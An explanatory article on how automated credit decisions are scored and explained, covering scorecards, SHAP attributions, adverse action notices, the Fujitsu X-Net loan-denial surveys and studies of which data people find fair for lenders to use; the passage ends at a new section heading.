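# Acceptable reasons for automated credit decisions, and how they differ from the variables in credit-scoring datasets

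## How an automated credit decision is made, and what a reason for it must do

An automated credit decision is a lender's approval or refusal of a credit application, based mainly on a statistical model's estimate of how likely the applicant is to fall behind on payments. Banks and card issuers make such decisions, and so do phone companies and online shops that let customers pay later. Rejected applicants usually want to know why, and in many countries the law entitles them to some answer. But the model uses variables such as the share of a card limit in use or the age of the applicant's oldest account, while people without training in lending think of income, work, debts and savings. A lender may therefore struggle to give a reason that both describes the model accurately and makes sense to the applicant.

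### One application, from the form to the refusal

An applicant in the United States wants to borrow $12,000 to buy a car. The loan comes from a survey scenario in *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (Chander and Srinivasan, 2019), but the applicant's own figures below are invented.

The applicant first fills out a form stating her income, job and existing debts. By signing it, she also allows the lender to get information about her from other sources. For example, under the application terms of Ford Credit, the carmaker's finance company, the lender may obtain her credit report and employment history, verify her income, and exchange information about her credit experience. The dealer may also obtain a credit report and pass her application on to other finance companies.

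The credit report comes from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing and payment records and sells reports and scores to lenders. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion are the large American ones. FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* describes what their files contain: identifying details, each credit account with its opening date, limit, balance and payment history, the inquiries that lenders have made in the past two years, and any bankruptcies or debts in collection. (FICO designs the most widely used American credit scores but holds no credit files itself.)

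The lender computes features from the file and the form. A feature is one variable that a model takes as input, such as monthly income or the number of recent credit inquiries. The model uses the features to estimate the risk of default, which must first be defined. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) analyses a public dataset in which default means having been more than 90 days overdue at some point within 24 months. The dataset covers 10,459 Americans who had asked for a line of credit against their homes, with 23 features for each, all from bureau records.

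The traditional model is a scorecard, which gives points for each feature and adds them up. Bücker and colleagues built one in the way the industry does. They cut each feature into a few classes, for instance ranges of months since the last late payment. Each class then received a number that compares how common it is among people who defaulted with how common it is among people who paid. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, weighted these numbers, and features that added too little dropped out, which left sixteen. Finally they rescaled the result so that 500 points meant odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower would pay, with every 20 points doubling the odds:

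score = 500 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 50)

The process involves some judgement. The automatic procedure grouped applicants into classes by months since their last late payment, but the default rate did not fall steadily as that time increased. The competition for which FICO had released the data required a steady relation, so the analysts merged two classes by hand. Without the merger, some applicants would have lost points because their last late payment was longer ago, which lenders would not want to give as a reason in a letter.

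Suppose the car lender uses a much smaller scorecard on the same scale, with four features. Applicants get 60 points if they use less than 30% of their card limits, 40 if they use between 30% and 70%, and 15 if they use more. The other features work the same way, and everyone starts with 320 base points.

| Feature | The applicant | Her points | Average points of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
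| Share of card limits in use | 82% | 15 | 42 | −27 |
| Months since oldest account opened | 19 | 20 | 42 | −22 |
| Credit inquiries, past 12 months | 3 | 35 | 37 | −2 |
| Missed payments, past 24 months | 0 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Base points | | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| Total | | 460 | 501 | −41 |

Her 460 points correspond to odds of 12.5 to 1, or a default risk of about 7%. The last column is a simple feature attribution: it assigns each feature a share of the gap between her score and the average. Her heavy card use and short credit history account for nearly all of the shortfall, and her clean payment record offsets a little of it.

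This ease of division is one of three reasons Bücker and colleagues gave in 2020 for the industry's attachment to logistic regression, which they still called its gold standard. The others were that auditors know how to read such models and that lenders can monitor them feature by feature. Many newer models do not add points. In a model made of hundreds of decision trees, the effect of a short credit history may depend on how many cards the applicant has and how fully she uses them, so there is no column of points to read. Feature attribution methods construct one afterwards. SHAP, a widely used method described in *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), treats each feature value as a player in a cooperative game and the model's output as the payout. It calculates how much the output changes when a feature value is added to many different subsets of the others, and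 combines those changes into one contribution. The contributions and the average prediction sum to the applicant's prediction, as in the table.

Bauer and colleagues warn that a positive SHAP value for a feature does not mean that raising the feature would raise the score. To advise an applicant on what to change, a lender needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

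The lender turns a score into a decision by setting a cut-off. Here the cut-off is 480 points, which corresponds to a default risk of about 4%, and the applicant falls short. If she had used 65% of her card limits, she would have scored 485 and passed. Another lender might have accepted her as she was, because each lender has its own standard for approval, as FICO points out. Lenders also set their own thresholds for prices. One may keep its lowest interest rate for people with FICO scores above 730, and another for those above 760. So whether a score is "too low" always depends partly on how much risk the lender is willing to take.

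Lenders also check whether the applicant can afford the loan. A person may have paid every bill for ten years and still earn too little to repay a new loan. A common measure is the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income before tax that goes to debt payments. According to Experian's *Does Income Affect Credit Scores?*, American mortgage lenders typically want it no higher than 43%, and many want 36% or less. Car lenders may use a different limit. The applicant earns $3,000 a month and pays $600 on existing debts. The car loan would add about $290 a month, bringing her ratio to roughly 30%, which is below even the stricter mortgage limit.

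The lender therefore refuses her credit because of her score and sends an adverse action notice, the letter that US law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. The lender must state the principal reasons for the decision in the letter. Here, the reasons are that she is using much of her card limits and opened her first account recently.

### The bureau's data and the lender's data

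Her income played no part in that refusal, although she had stated it on the form and the lender had checked it. The lender used income only in the affordability test. Other lenders put it into the scoring model; Bauer and colleagues count income and employment history among the traditional inputs to credit scoring. So whether "income" can be a true reason for a refusal depends on whose model produced the score and which step the applicant failed.

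Bureau scores usually don't take income into account. FICO's scores use only information on the credit report. Payment history makes up about 35% of the score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. Salary and savings are not used. The report may include an employer's name, but only to identify the person. Experian, which compiles credit reports, also says they leave out income and employment status. Consumers often assume that income counts. In FICO's *Does making a high salary automatically mean one is a good credit risk?*, a FICO employee recalls repeatedly hearing from people who thought their score must be wrong because they earned so much.

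Germany has the same division. Its best-known bureau, SCHUFA, holds no information on income, assets or occupation, according to *Antworten auf Ihre Fragen zur SCHUFA*, a customer Q&A from the German bank OLB. OLB says its own credit decisions usually also draw on data that SCHUFA lacks, such as income and assets. The data categories in SCHUFA's privacy notice (2023) are consistent with this. They include names and addresses, current accounts, loans and credit cards, unpaid claims, and entries in public debtor registers. Lenders supply some of this data. Santander's *Information zur Datenübermittlung und Datenerfassung Auskunfteien* (2025), a notice to its German customers, states that the bank reports to SCHUFA on the application for an account or loan, how the contract is carried out and ends, and any breaches of it.

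Credit bureaus can collect the information that SCHUFA lacks. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg notes that SCHUFA records only how well people keep to their contracts, while other German data companies specialise in occupation, income and assets.

The division also makes it unclear who owes the applicant a reason. SCHUFA maintains that only its business partner makes the decision, though it accepts that the European Union's rules on automated decisions apply where a partner relies heavily on its score. The bank may know the score and its own cut-off but not how every item in the bureau's file affected the score. An applicant who asks the bank about the file and the bureau about the refusal can therefore get correct answers from both without learning why she was refused.

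### Four demands on a reason

Bauer and colleagues write that applicants may want reasons to help them decide whether to take legal action, for instance if they suspect discrimination, or to find out how to improve their score. They add that explanations matter most when the outcome is a surprise, because people then need to reconcile it with what they believed about themselves. Developers have other purposes. Chander and Srinivasan give the example of telling a refused applicant that her profile resembled that of another person who was refused. This may help a developer validate the model, but it is of little help to the applicant.

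A reason given to a refused applicant must meet four separate requirements. She must understand which fact about her it refers to. She must consider that fact a fair ground for refusing a loan, even if she dislikes the result. She must have what researchers call recourse, meaning that some change within her reach would turn the refusal into an approval. Finally, the reason must be faithful to the model, meaning that the fact actually drove the model's output.

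A person may understand a reason for refusing credit and still think it unfair. Chander and Srinivasan conflate the two when they write that people find factors such as an unstable job or a low income "comprehensible and therefore acceptable". SCHUFA, for example, counts inquiries from online shops, phone companies and other service providers against a person, on the grounds that defaults are statistically more frequent where there have been several inquiries. Anyone can understand "several online shops asked about your credit", but a customer who then paid all of them on time may well deny that it is a fair reason to refuse her a car loan.

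"Your income is too low" has the opposite fault. It is false, although many people would consider it a fair reason for a refusal. The applicant's income passed the only test that used it. If she believed the letter and took a second job, her score would still be 460.

Paying down her cards would help the applicant, and she could act on this reason within weeks if she understood it. But the lender might word it as "trades with high utilization ratio", where "trades" means credit accounts. Chander and Srinivasan cite this phrase as unhelpful to applicants.

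Lastly, a reason can be true but leave the applicant with nothing she can do about it. SCHUFA normally keeps the record of a payment default for three years after the person settles the debt, or for 18 months if she settled it within 100 days of the report and has no other negative entries. A borrower whose lender refuses her over a default she settled last year can understand the reason, and may even find it fair, but she can only wait for the record to be deleted.

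Truth is the one demand on a reason that the applicant cannot check herself. She knows whether she understands the reason and whether it seems fair to her, and she can find out whether she can follow it by trying. Only someone with access to the model can check whether the reason drove the score, and even then different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. Bauer and colleagues see a risk that a bank could abuse this by presenting the counterfactuals that place responsibility on the applicant, such as a higher income or a longer credit history, and leaving out those that would reveal an illegal pattern behind the refusal.

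To meet all four demands, a lender would do best to use a model whose features people already understand and think fair, because it could then report what drove the score without having to restate it in other terms. Chander and Srinivasan reported that existing datasets seldom contain the features that users accept as grounds for a loan decision, such as assets, income and debt. This is puzzling, because lenders ask for this information on the application form. Either the datasets researchers use to train models differ from what lenders hold, or these features are more common in existing datasets than Chander and Srinivasan reported.

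## Asking people for reasons: the loan-denial surveys published in 2019

Chander and Srinivasan's claim about datasets rests on a series of online surveys. Working at Fujitsu Laboratories of America, they wanted a collection of reasons that would make sense to someone who had been denied a loan. They knew of none, so they built one and called it X-Net. Two short workshop papers describe X-Net. Chander and Srinivasan's paper gives the fuller account of the surveys. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (Srinivasan, Chander and Pezeshkpour, 2019) covers them briefly and uses the results to train a text generator.

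### Four rounds of one question

The team recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Every participant read the same story, in which a bank's AI system has refused someone a $12,000 car loan and the applicant wants to know why. Each participant then wrote up to ten explanations.

The participants' role is not entirely clear. Both papers state that participants imagined themselves as the applicant, but Chander and Srinivasan also describe the task as giving explanations to the applicant. People may think of their own circumstances when they imagine being refused, but repeat what they have heard banks say when they explain a refusal to someone else.

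The team ran the survey four times and changed what participants saw.

| Round | Participants | What they saw besides the story | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Details of the applicant, such as an income of $28,000 a year | Mostly reasons based on those details |
| 2 | 50 | Five broad kinds of information the AI might use, such as credit score and annual income | Reasons based on those five, and no others |
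| 3 | 50 | Nothing | Varied reasons, many of them unique |
| 4 | 200 | Nothing, but a request for both useful and useless explanations | Varied reasons of both kinds |

In round 1, the team included details about the applicant to make her realistic. But someone who reads that she earns $28,000 a year will naturally assume the figure matters and explain the refusal by her income. In round 2, the team therefore dropped the figures and kept only general headings, but the headings had much the same effect. Answers began to vary only when the team removed the headings too.

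The surveys are a rough experiment on prompting. The team gives its impression of the answers but no counts. Round 1 had only ten participants, and the rounds ran one after another, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see a list or not. The size of the effect is unknown. Still, if 50 people stayed within five headings and the next 50 gave a wide range of answers, chance is an unlikely explanation. Offering people a list of reasons can show which ones they prefer, but it is a poor way to learn which reasons they would have come up with on their own.

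Round 3 also contained prompts. The story mentions a bank, a car and a sum of money, and the request for up to ten explanations encourages variety. A participant who would otherwise have written only "bad credit" may guess at more reasons to fill the remaining spaces. Knowing which reason each person wrote first would help, but neither paper reports this.

Round 4 also asked participants for useless explanations, so that the team could learn what makes an explanation poor, and the team then used this version to collect the data. Neither paper states whether X-Net includes the useless explanations. If it does, some of its reasons are ones that participants offered as examples of what an applicant should not be told. X-Net contains 2,432 responses, but two hundred people writing ten explanations each would produce at most 2,000. The rest must come from other rounds, additional people, or participants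 who wrote more than ten, and neither paper states which.

### From 2,432 sentences to 60 reasons

Linguists corrected the sentences and gave each one two labels, a broad reason such as "job" and a specific reason such as "unstable job". Chander and Srinivasan count 16 broad reasons, each with two to seven specific reasons, for a total of 60 specific reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues give the total only as "less than a hundred". *Generating User-Friendly Explanations for Loan Denials Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Srinivasan and Chander, 2020), a later article from Fujitsu, gives both "less than a hundred" and 100. The figure of 60 is probably the best one to use, because it is the most precise and comes from the paper devoted to the surveys.

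Credit, job, income and debt were the most frequent broad reasons, with credit first. The three publications name these specific reasons under them:

| Broad reason | Specific reasons |
|---|---|
| Credit | no credit, limited credit, low credit, limited credit history |
| Job | no job, unstable job, no job history, limited job history, unstable job history |
| Income | no income, low income, unstable income |
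| Debt | current debt, loan history |

A few participants mentioned a failed background check or an incomplete application, and others cited a lack of collateral. Some explanations appeared only once. Neither workshop paper gives the full list of 60 or the number of sentences for each, so readers cannot convert "most frequent" into a percentage.

The ranking also depends on how the reasons were labeled. A record of late loan payments could go under "debt" as loan history or under "credit" as a poor credit record. Srinivasan and colleagues thank three people for annotating the data but do not report how often the annotators agreed. "Low credit" is also an odd reason because it often just means a low credit score. For the car buyer with 460 points, it would be true and easy to understand but circular, and she would learn nothing from it about her card use or her short credit history.

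The annotators followed editing rules that went well beyond correcting grammar. The team first discarded answers that lacked necessary detail, such as that the applicant "is poor", which leaves open what being poor means, and biased answers, such as that the applicant "is a woman". The annotators then recast the remaining answers in forms that cognitive science research had found helpful. Some became if-then rules, for instance that the bank cannot grant a loan if annual income is below a certain amount. Others became statements of cause, for instance that the bank refused because the credit score was too low. Finally, the team rewrote the explanations in a more sympathetic tone, with one version that informs the applicant and another that suggests what to do.

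These rules suit a collection of model sentences for banks much better than they suit a study of what people think. A participant who wrote "because she is a woman" may have meant that banks discriminate, a belief about lending that a researcher would want to record. "Poor" may be vague, but it may also be exactly how people understand a refusal. When the team removed the biased answers, it was the team, not the participants, that judged which reasons were legitimate, and the two papers report no other judgement of legitimacy.

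### Does this support the claim about datasets?

To show that datasets seldom contain the features people accept, Chander and Srinivasan would have needed a list of reasons people accept, a list of the features in named datasets, and a rule for deciding when a reason matches a feature. The surveys provided a list of reasons people can think of, which are not necessarily reasons they accept.

The wording of the companion paper shifts from reasons people can think of to reasons they accept. In describing their data, Srinivasan and colleagues write that the reasons "provided by workers" seldom appeared as features. In their conclusion, they call the same reasons "acceptable to users". They don't report having anyone rate whether the reasons were acceptable, and neither paper gives an acceptance rate for any reason.

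The participants also did not judge the features. Chander and Srinivasan dismiss phrases such as "trades with high utilization ratio" as unhelpful to applicants, but they describe no round in which participants saw these phrases. At most, the surveys could show that nobody volunteered such jargon, which is unsurprising. Someone who would never write "high utilization ratio" might still accept "you are using 82% of your card limits" as a reason.

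There is some evidence that people understand the idea behind this feature and can use it to explain a refusal, whether or not they would understand its name. In May 2023, U.S. News & World Report surveyed people whose credit card applications had failed. According to WTOP's *When Denied a Credit Card, a Third Point to Low Credit Scores* (2023), 11.2% of them gave "using too much credit" as the reason.

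Chander and Srinivasan do not state how they matched reasons to features, which matters most for reasons about credit history. Suppose a participant writes "limited credit history" and a dataset contains the months since the oldest account was opened. If these count as a match because they describe the same fact, the data cover the most frequent reason in X-Net well; the FICO dataset that Bücker and colleagues analysed consists entirely of features from credit bureau records. If only identical words count, almost no reason will match a feature. Chander and Srinivasan also do not name the datasets they examined or count the features in them. Their claim is most plausible for income, jobs and assets, which bureau scores usually leave out, but the surveys cannot support it as a general statement about acceptable reasons.

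Participants might consider a reason unfair even if they offered and understood it. A marketing article from Credit One Bank, an American card issuer, reports a survey in which 62% of people who had been refused were surprised by the decision, and nearly 44% considered credit scores an unfair measure of financial responsibility. The article deserves little weight on its own. By contrast, *If I don't have credit, I don't have anything* (Collins, Halpern-Meekin and colleagues, 2023) describes in-depth interviews with 72 low-income American mothers, who were well aware of credit scoring, wanted good credit, and did not reject the system as illegitimate. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can think a score measures her badly and still accept that lenders will use one. But neither could be predicted from the fact that people often mention credit.

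### What refused borrowers report

The refusals in the Fujitsu surveys were hypothetical, and the papers do not report how many participants had ever been refused a loan. The participants' answers may therefore reflect a stereotype of bank lending. Surveys of real borrowers offer a partial check, and an early one predates X-Net by 36 years.

The Survey Research Center's *1983 Survey of Consumer Finances* (1983) asked Americans whether a lender had recently turned them down or given them less credit than they wanted, and if so, what reasons they had been given. People who had thought of applying but changed their minds because they expected a refusal were asked separately why they had expected it. This second question is close to the one Fujitsu asked, but it concerned a real loan the person had wanted.

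The codebook for classifying the answers has categories for credit records, the amount of debt, assets or collateral, type of work, time in the current job, lack of a job, and income. So the four main reasons in X-Net were already familiar in 1983. The codebook also has categories for sex, race, marital status, neighbourhood, and unspecified "discrimination". Fujitsu's editing rules would have removed at least some of these. The codebook doesn't include the frequency of each answer, so it can't be used to confirm that credit was the most common reason.

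More recent surveys include frequencies but use different questions. Freddie Mac (2022), a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, surveyed 1,531 people whose mortgage applications had failed in the previous four years. Three in five said the reasons they were given included debt or credit problems. But Freddie Mac's *Consumer Survey Questionnaire* shows that respondents chose from a fixed list, which included low credit scores, too much debt, insufficient income and a short or unstable employment history. This in effect repeated round 2 of the Fujitsu surveys. A separate question asked whether respondents felt there had been another reason, and the possible answers included discrimination by race or gender. This sensibly separates the lender's stated reasons from the borrower's suspicions while still recording both.

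In the credit card survey reported by WTOP, the most common answer was a credit score that was too low, at 31.2%, followed by too little credit history, at 17%. With excessive use of credit, late payments, accounts in default and too many recent applications, reasons drawn from the credit record made up about 80% of the total. Another 10.5% named too much debt compared with income. No answer in the published list concerns a job, one of the four main reasons in X-Net. The difference may be related to the product, since card issuers and car lenders may ask about different things. It may also arise because respondents chose from a set list of answers, as the article does not make clear whether they used their own words.

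A third possibility is that lenders had prompted the real borrowers' answers. About 44% of the respondents said they had read the adverse action notice. Someone who has read that her credit history is too short will probably repeat it when a survey asks why she was refused. Her answer is then evidence of what the lender wrote and what she remembered, and only indirectly of how she would explain the refusal herself. Surveying real applicants avoids the problem of imagined refusals but introduces a prompt that the Fujitsu team had excluded.

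### Repeating the study

Nobody appears to have asked a new group of loan applicants Fujitsu's open question since. The 2020 article by Srinivasan and Chander adds no survey data. It states that the workers "were provided with" descriptions of the reasons, which would defeat the purpose of an open question. This is probably a mistake, because according to the earlier papers the workers wrote the descriptions themselves.

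Other researchers have mostly supplied the reasons themselves. Despite its title, *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) took its credit explanations from rules that an algorithm had learned from FICO's data. The researchers first removed a feature resembling a credit score because it made the explanations more opaque, which fits the complaint above about "low credit". The rules yielded nine explanations, seven of them for refusals.

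In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), participants considered applicants such as Judith, who wants $5,600 to start a business and has the worst possible credit rating, and chose among ready-made explanations. Participants in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) were told that an algorithm had refused them a €1,500 loan on the basis of six listed facts, a design close to the one Fujitsu had abandoned after round 1. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants picked the more useful of two pieces of feedback about the same feature. Researchers can use all of these designs to compare forms of explanation, but not to discover a reason they did not think of themselves.

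The best model for a new study is a survey about hiring. In *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022) surveyed 141 people who had recently applied for jobs through an Australian website. They first asked an open question about what an explanation for a rejection should contain. They then showed people a list of possible contents, in random order, and asked them to rate each item and then choose just one.

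The order of the questions made a difference. When respondents answered in their own words, only 12% asked for information about other applicants. When they later had to choose from a list the one thing they most wanted to know, 24% chose the characteristics of successful applicants. The two figures are not fully comparable, because only the second question limited respondents to a single choice. In the open answers, thirteen people also asked for the truth, for honesty or for the "real reason", which the list did not include. If the researchers had started with the list, they might never have learned that some applicants doubted whether the reasons would be true.

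Olckers and colleagues offer their survey as a template for other fields, and it could easily be adapted to loans. Finding participants would be harder. Their invitation went to nearly 13,000 people and offered no reward, and about 1% completed the survey. At that rate, a lender would have to write to more than 18,000 refused applicants to get 200 answers, so it would do better to pay them. Participants could also be recruited from the general public. Bankrate (2025), an American financial comparison site, found that 45% of Americans had applied for a loan or financial product within a year, and that 7% of those applicants had been refused a car loan or lease. That is about 3% of the population, so finding 200 would mean screening about 6,300 people. Adding one open question to an existing survey might be cheaper. For example, the credit access survey described in the New York Fed's *Consumers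 Report Higher Credit Rejection Rates, Expect Fewer Credit Applications* (2024) already asks consumers about their experiences with credit every four months.

If the lender cooperates, researchers should ask applicants the open question before the adverse action notice arrives. Otherwise they should at least record who has read the notice. They should keep every answer in its original words, including "poor" and "a woman", and note which reason each person gave first. Two coders could then sort the answers independently and report how often they agreed. To measure the effect of prompting, the researchers could show a list of features to a randomly chosen half of the participants before asking the open question.

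In the second part, all participants would rate the features that a real model uses. Each feature would appear under its technical name for some participants and in plain words for others, so that a bad name would not lower a good feature's rating. Participants would say whether they understand each feature and whether a lender may fairly refuse a loan because of it.

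## Asking people which information a lender may fairly use

Researchers have already done much of the second part of such a study, but they have usually asked about broad kinds of information, such as a credit report, rather than the separate features inside it. The most useful survey is in the sociologist Barbara Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021). The polling company YouGov questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults for it in February 2019.

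Each respondent read two scenarios in random order. In one, a lender plans to use certain information to predict who will fail to repay a loan on time, and will charge those people more interest or refuse to lend to them. In the other, a car insurer plans to predict who will file a claim, and will charge those people more or refuse to insure them. Respondents saw 16 kinds of information for each company, one at a time, and rated the use of each from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). They also read that, according to the company's statistical analysis, every item helped predict the outcome.

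Unlike X-Net, these ratings show which information people think a company may fairly use.

### Sixteen kinds of information

The table gives the average ratings from the supplement to Kiviat's article. The last column shows the same item's rating in the car insurance scenario, if she asked about it there.

| Information | Lender | Car insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the rent on time | 3.97 | not asked |
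| Credit report or credit score | 3.82 | 2.76 |
| Pays the utility bill on time | 3.78 | not asked |
| Income | 3.58 | 2.37 |
| Pays the cable TV bill on time | 3.55 | not asked |
| Pays the childcare bill on time | 3.54 | not asked |
| Number of addresses in the past five years | 2.89 | 2.45 |
| Speeding tickets | 2.75 | 3.98 |
| Zip code | 2.37 | 2.58 |
| Smoking | 2.33 | not asked |
| College major | 2.12 | not asked |
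| Social media use | 1.99 | 1.80 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.97 | 1.70 |
| Sex or gender | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| Web sites visited | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.86 | 1.77 |

About three-quarters of respondents thought it somewhat or very fair for a lender to consider whether a person pays the rent on time, and 68% said the same of a credit report or score. Only 33% approved of using speeding tickets. For past addresses, 36% called their use fair and 37% called it unfair.

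Income ranked fourth, below the credit report and with about the same score as paying the cable TV bill on time. This is lower than one might expect, since people readily mention income when they explain a refusal.

Respondents thought a lender's use of grocery purchases or browsing history was about as unfair as its use of race, which US law forbids. The five items at the bottom lie within 0.13 points of each other, so their exact order means little. The fact that people choose their groceries did not make this data any more acceptable, though some scholars had expected people to accept data about their own behaviour more easily than data about traits they cannot change.

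People also judge the same information differently depending on its use. Three-quarters of respondents approved of car insurers considering speeding tickets, more than twice the share who approved of lenders doing so. By contrast, more approved of lenders considering credit reports (68%) than of insurers doing so (36%).

Kiviat's list leaves out jobs, savings and existing debts, which matter for loan refusals, and treats the credit report as a single item. The 68% who approved of using the report may have been thinking of missed payments. The figure doesn't show how many would also accept the use of the share of card limits in use or the age of the oldest account, which lenders take from the same report.

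### Why people approve or object

Kiviat also asked respondents to explain three of their ratings in their own words, two about past addresses (one for the lender and one for the insurer) and one about another item. From these answers she identified two tests that people apply: whether the information is related to what the company wants to predict, and whether it groups together people who differ morally.

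Respondents who rated an item as fair mostly wrote that it was related to repayment, and they usually explained the connection in one of two ways. Some pointed to a similar situation, reasoning that a person who pays other bills on time will probably pay a loan on time. Others drew a conclusion about character, reasoning that someone who moves often is unstable and therefore less likely to repay. Arguments about character can justify the use of data much less similar to loan repayment. Paying a utility bill is similar enough that no such argument is needed, but a respondent defending the use of speeding tickets has to argue that a reckless driver will also be a reckless borrower.

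Respondents who rated an item as unfair sometimes called it irrelevant, but more often they objected that it grouped together people whose situations were morally different. Past addresses are the clearest example. Suppose two borrowers have each had five addresses in five years. One left several apartments owing rent. The other is a soldier who has always paid what he owed but whom the army kept transferring. The lender's data show the same number of addresses for both, so if people who move this often default more than average, both will pay a higher interest rate.

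Respondents gave many good reasons for moving, including a better job, college, family and military transfers. One had moved a lot when young but had never failed to repay a loan. People who approved of the item instead pictured someone unsettled or running from obligations. Kiviat explains the even split by saying that Americans share the ideas that moving can be a bad sign and that it can be a sign of success, and that a person's rating depends on which one they think of. SCHUFA's address criterion has drawn complaints in Germany too.

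Many objections were about whether people could control the events reflected in their data. Medical bills can lower a credit score, rising rents can force people to move, and a former spouse can be late with the childcare payment. The data show what happened but not whether the person could have prevented it.

Kiviat argues that the objection is narrower than a general dislike of judging individuals by group averages, though a few respondents did write that the statistics might work for the lender while being unfair to the individual. Her insurance questions support this. Half the respondents thought it fair for an insurer to track how hard a person brakes and turns, but only about 30% approved of tracking when a person drives. Both practices involve a device in the car and a group average, but most people regard hard braking as bad driving, whereas a person on the road at 2 a.m. may be coming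 from a bar or going to a second job.

A lender could answer this objection by collecting more detail, for example by counting evictions instead of addresses. It would then have to find out why people moved, which some would consider an invasion of privacy.

Nobody in the survey rated the two reasons in the car buyer's letter, but the tests suggest how people might judge them. People can easily see why someone who uses 82% of her card limits might have trouble repaying a loan, but the figure groups a person who paid for an emergency with one who overspent. A credit history of 19 months is probably harder to defend, because it groups together young people, recent immigrants and people who have always avoided debt, all of whom may never have missed a payment. Missed payments would satisfy both tests best, but this applicant had none.

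### Is it enough that the data predict default?

Lenders often defend their use of unusual data by saying that it predicts default. American Express had been criticized for setting card limits partly by where customers shopped, and Kiviat quotes a company spokesperson as saying "it's purely math". Her survey shows that this argument does little to convince people. She told all respondents that every item predicted default, but the items' average ratings still ranged from 1.86 to 3.97. Some respondents cited the statistics when they defended an item, but far more relied on a connection that made sense to them. Others denied that any correlation existed.

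The wording leaves some doubt about why the argument failed. Respondents read that the lender *says* each item helps predict default. A person who rated grocery purchases as very unfair may have thought that predicting default does not justify using them, or may not have believed the lender.

Research on individual features suggests that people's judgements of fairness depend heavily on what they believe about each feature. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found only six studies of how fair people consider the input features of automated decisions. Others have built on the method of a criminal justice study, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). In that study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people about ten features of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.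 More than half of the respondents judged five of the ten unfair, although none of them was race or gender. The researchers also asked whether each feature was, for example, relevant, reliable, private or the result of a person's own choice, and could predict most of the fairness judgements from the answers.

In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) applied the method to six kinds of decision, including loans, with 2,157 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The loan features were closer to an application form than Kiviat's list was: loan amount, income, age, gender, marital and family status, number of dependents, education, employment status, credit history and the value of property owned. Participants rated the fairness of using each one on a seven-point scale, and indicated how much they agreed with statements about its properties.

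Albach found that, with some exceptions, people's opinion of whether a feature made the decision more accurate was a better predictor of whether they considered it fair than any combination of the other seven properties. This held for all six kinds of decision. A formula fitted to answers about one kind also predicted judgements about another with about 80% accuracy, so people seem to reason about loans much as they do about bail.

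This result is compatible with Kiviat's, despite seeming to be its opposite, if people have to be convinced of the accuracy themselves. They are often convinced by a connection they can follow, such as the one between paying rent and paying off a loan, but not by a lender's assurance that groceries predict default. Opinions about fairness may also influence opinions about accuracy, since a person who dislikes the use of gender may be reluctant to admit that it improves predictions. Albach measured both opinions in the same survey, so the results cannot show which came first.

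A similar difficulty arises in *Discrimination and AI in insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch survey that asked 999 adults about ways of setting insurance premiums. How logical people found the practices accounted for 84% of the variation in how fair they found them. That figure may be so high because many respondents saw little difference between the two statements they were rating, "I find it logical that the insurer determines the premium like this" and "I think this practice is fair". Whether people felt they could influence the premium accounted for 54% of the variation in perceived fairness.

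### Which features people want to protect

Kiviat's respondents saw a short description of each item but no model. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let participants examine a working model, a logistic regression that classified people as good or bad credit risks. It used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 people by 20 features. The team recruited 30 people without training in AI, 14 of whom had applied for a loan before, and spent nearly two hours with each. Two of the researchers work for Fujitsu, the company behind X-Net.

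Participants chose features on which they wanted to check the model's decisions for discrimination, not features that a bank should use. They ranked the features they chose, selected a definition of fairness for each, and stated how much unfairness they would tolerate. For example, a participant who chose gender might require that creditworthy women and creditworthy men have the same chance of a good rating.

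The researchers analysed the choices of 26 people. They chose gender and foreign worker status most often, with 21 each, followed by age with 20. AI specialists who work with this dataset often check only these three, but the participants chose about six features on average. Fifteen chose whether the applicant had a telephone, twelve the number of dependents and ten the purpose of the loan. At least one person chose each feature except the amount of credit.

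Participants gave two main arguments for protecting gender, age and foreign worker status. Sixteen said that such features had nothing to do with repaying a loan, and twelve objected to discrimination based on inborn traits or social labels. Nine complained that other features, such as the telephone, did not capture anything useful about the applicant. Eight did not want the model to prejudge people's choices. One of them asked how anyone could decide that one purpose for a loan was better than another.

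Nineteen participants raised ability to repay in connection with features such as job and credit history, which they also chose but ranked lower. So a participant who selected credit history did not necessarily want banks to ignore it. The meaning is clearer for the telephone feature, because six people required that changing it alone should not change the decision. In effect, they said it should not count.

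The most direct evidence of what people think a bank should use comes from four participants whom the researchers left out of the main analysis. The researchers had asked them to check the model's decisions, but these four instead discussed what the model should consider. They wanted it to rely on features that show whether someone can afford a loan, such as the credit amount, existing credits and the checking account, and to disregard gender. Three of the other 26 also named features the model should not use: telephone, gender, foreign worker status and length of residence. Length of residence is close to the item that divided Kiviat's respondents.

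The study had only 26 participants, mostly young and with university degrees, and ten of them changed their ranking during the session. It is better evidence of how people argue about features than of how many hold each view.

### An experiment with money

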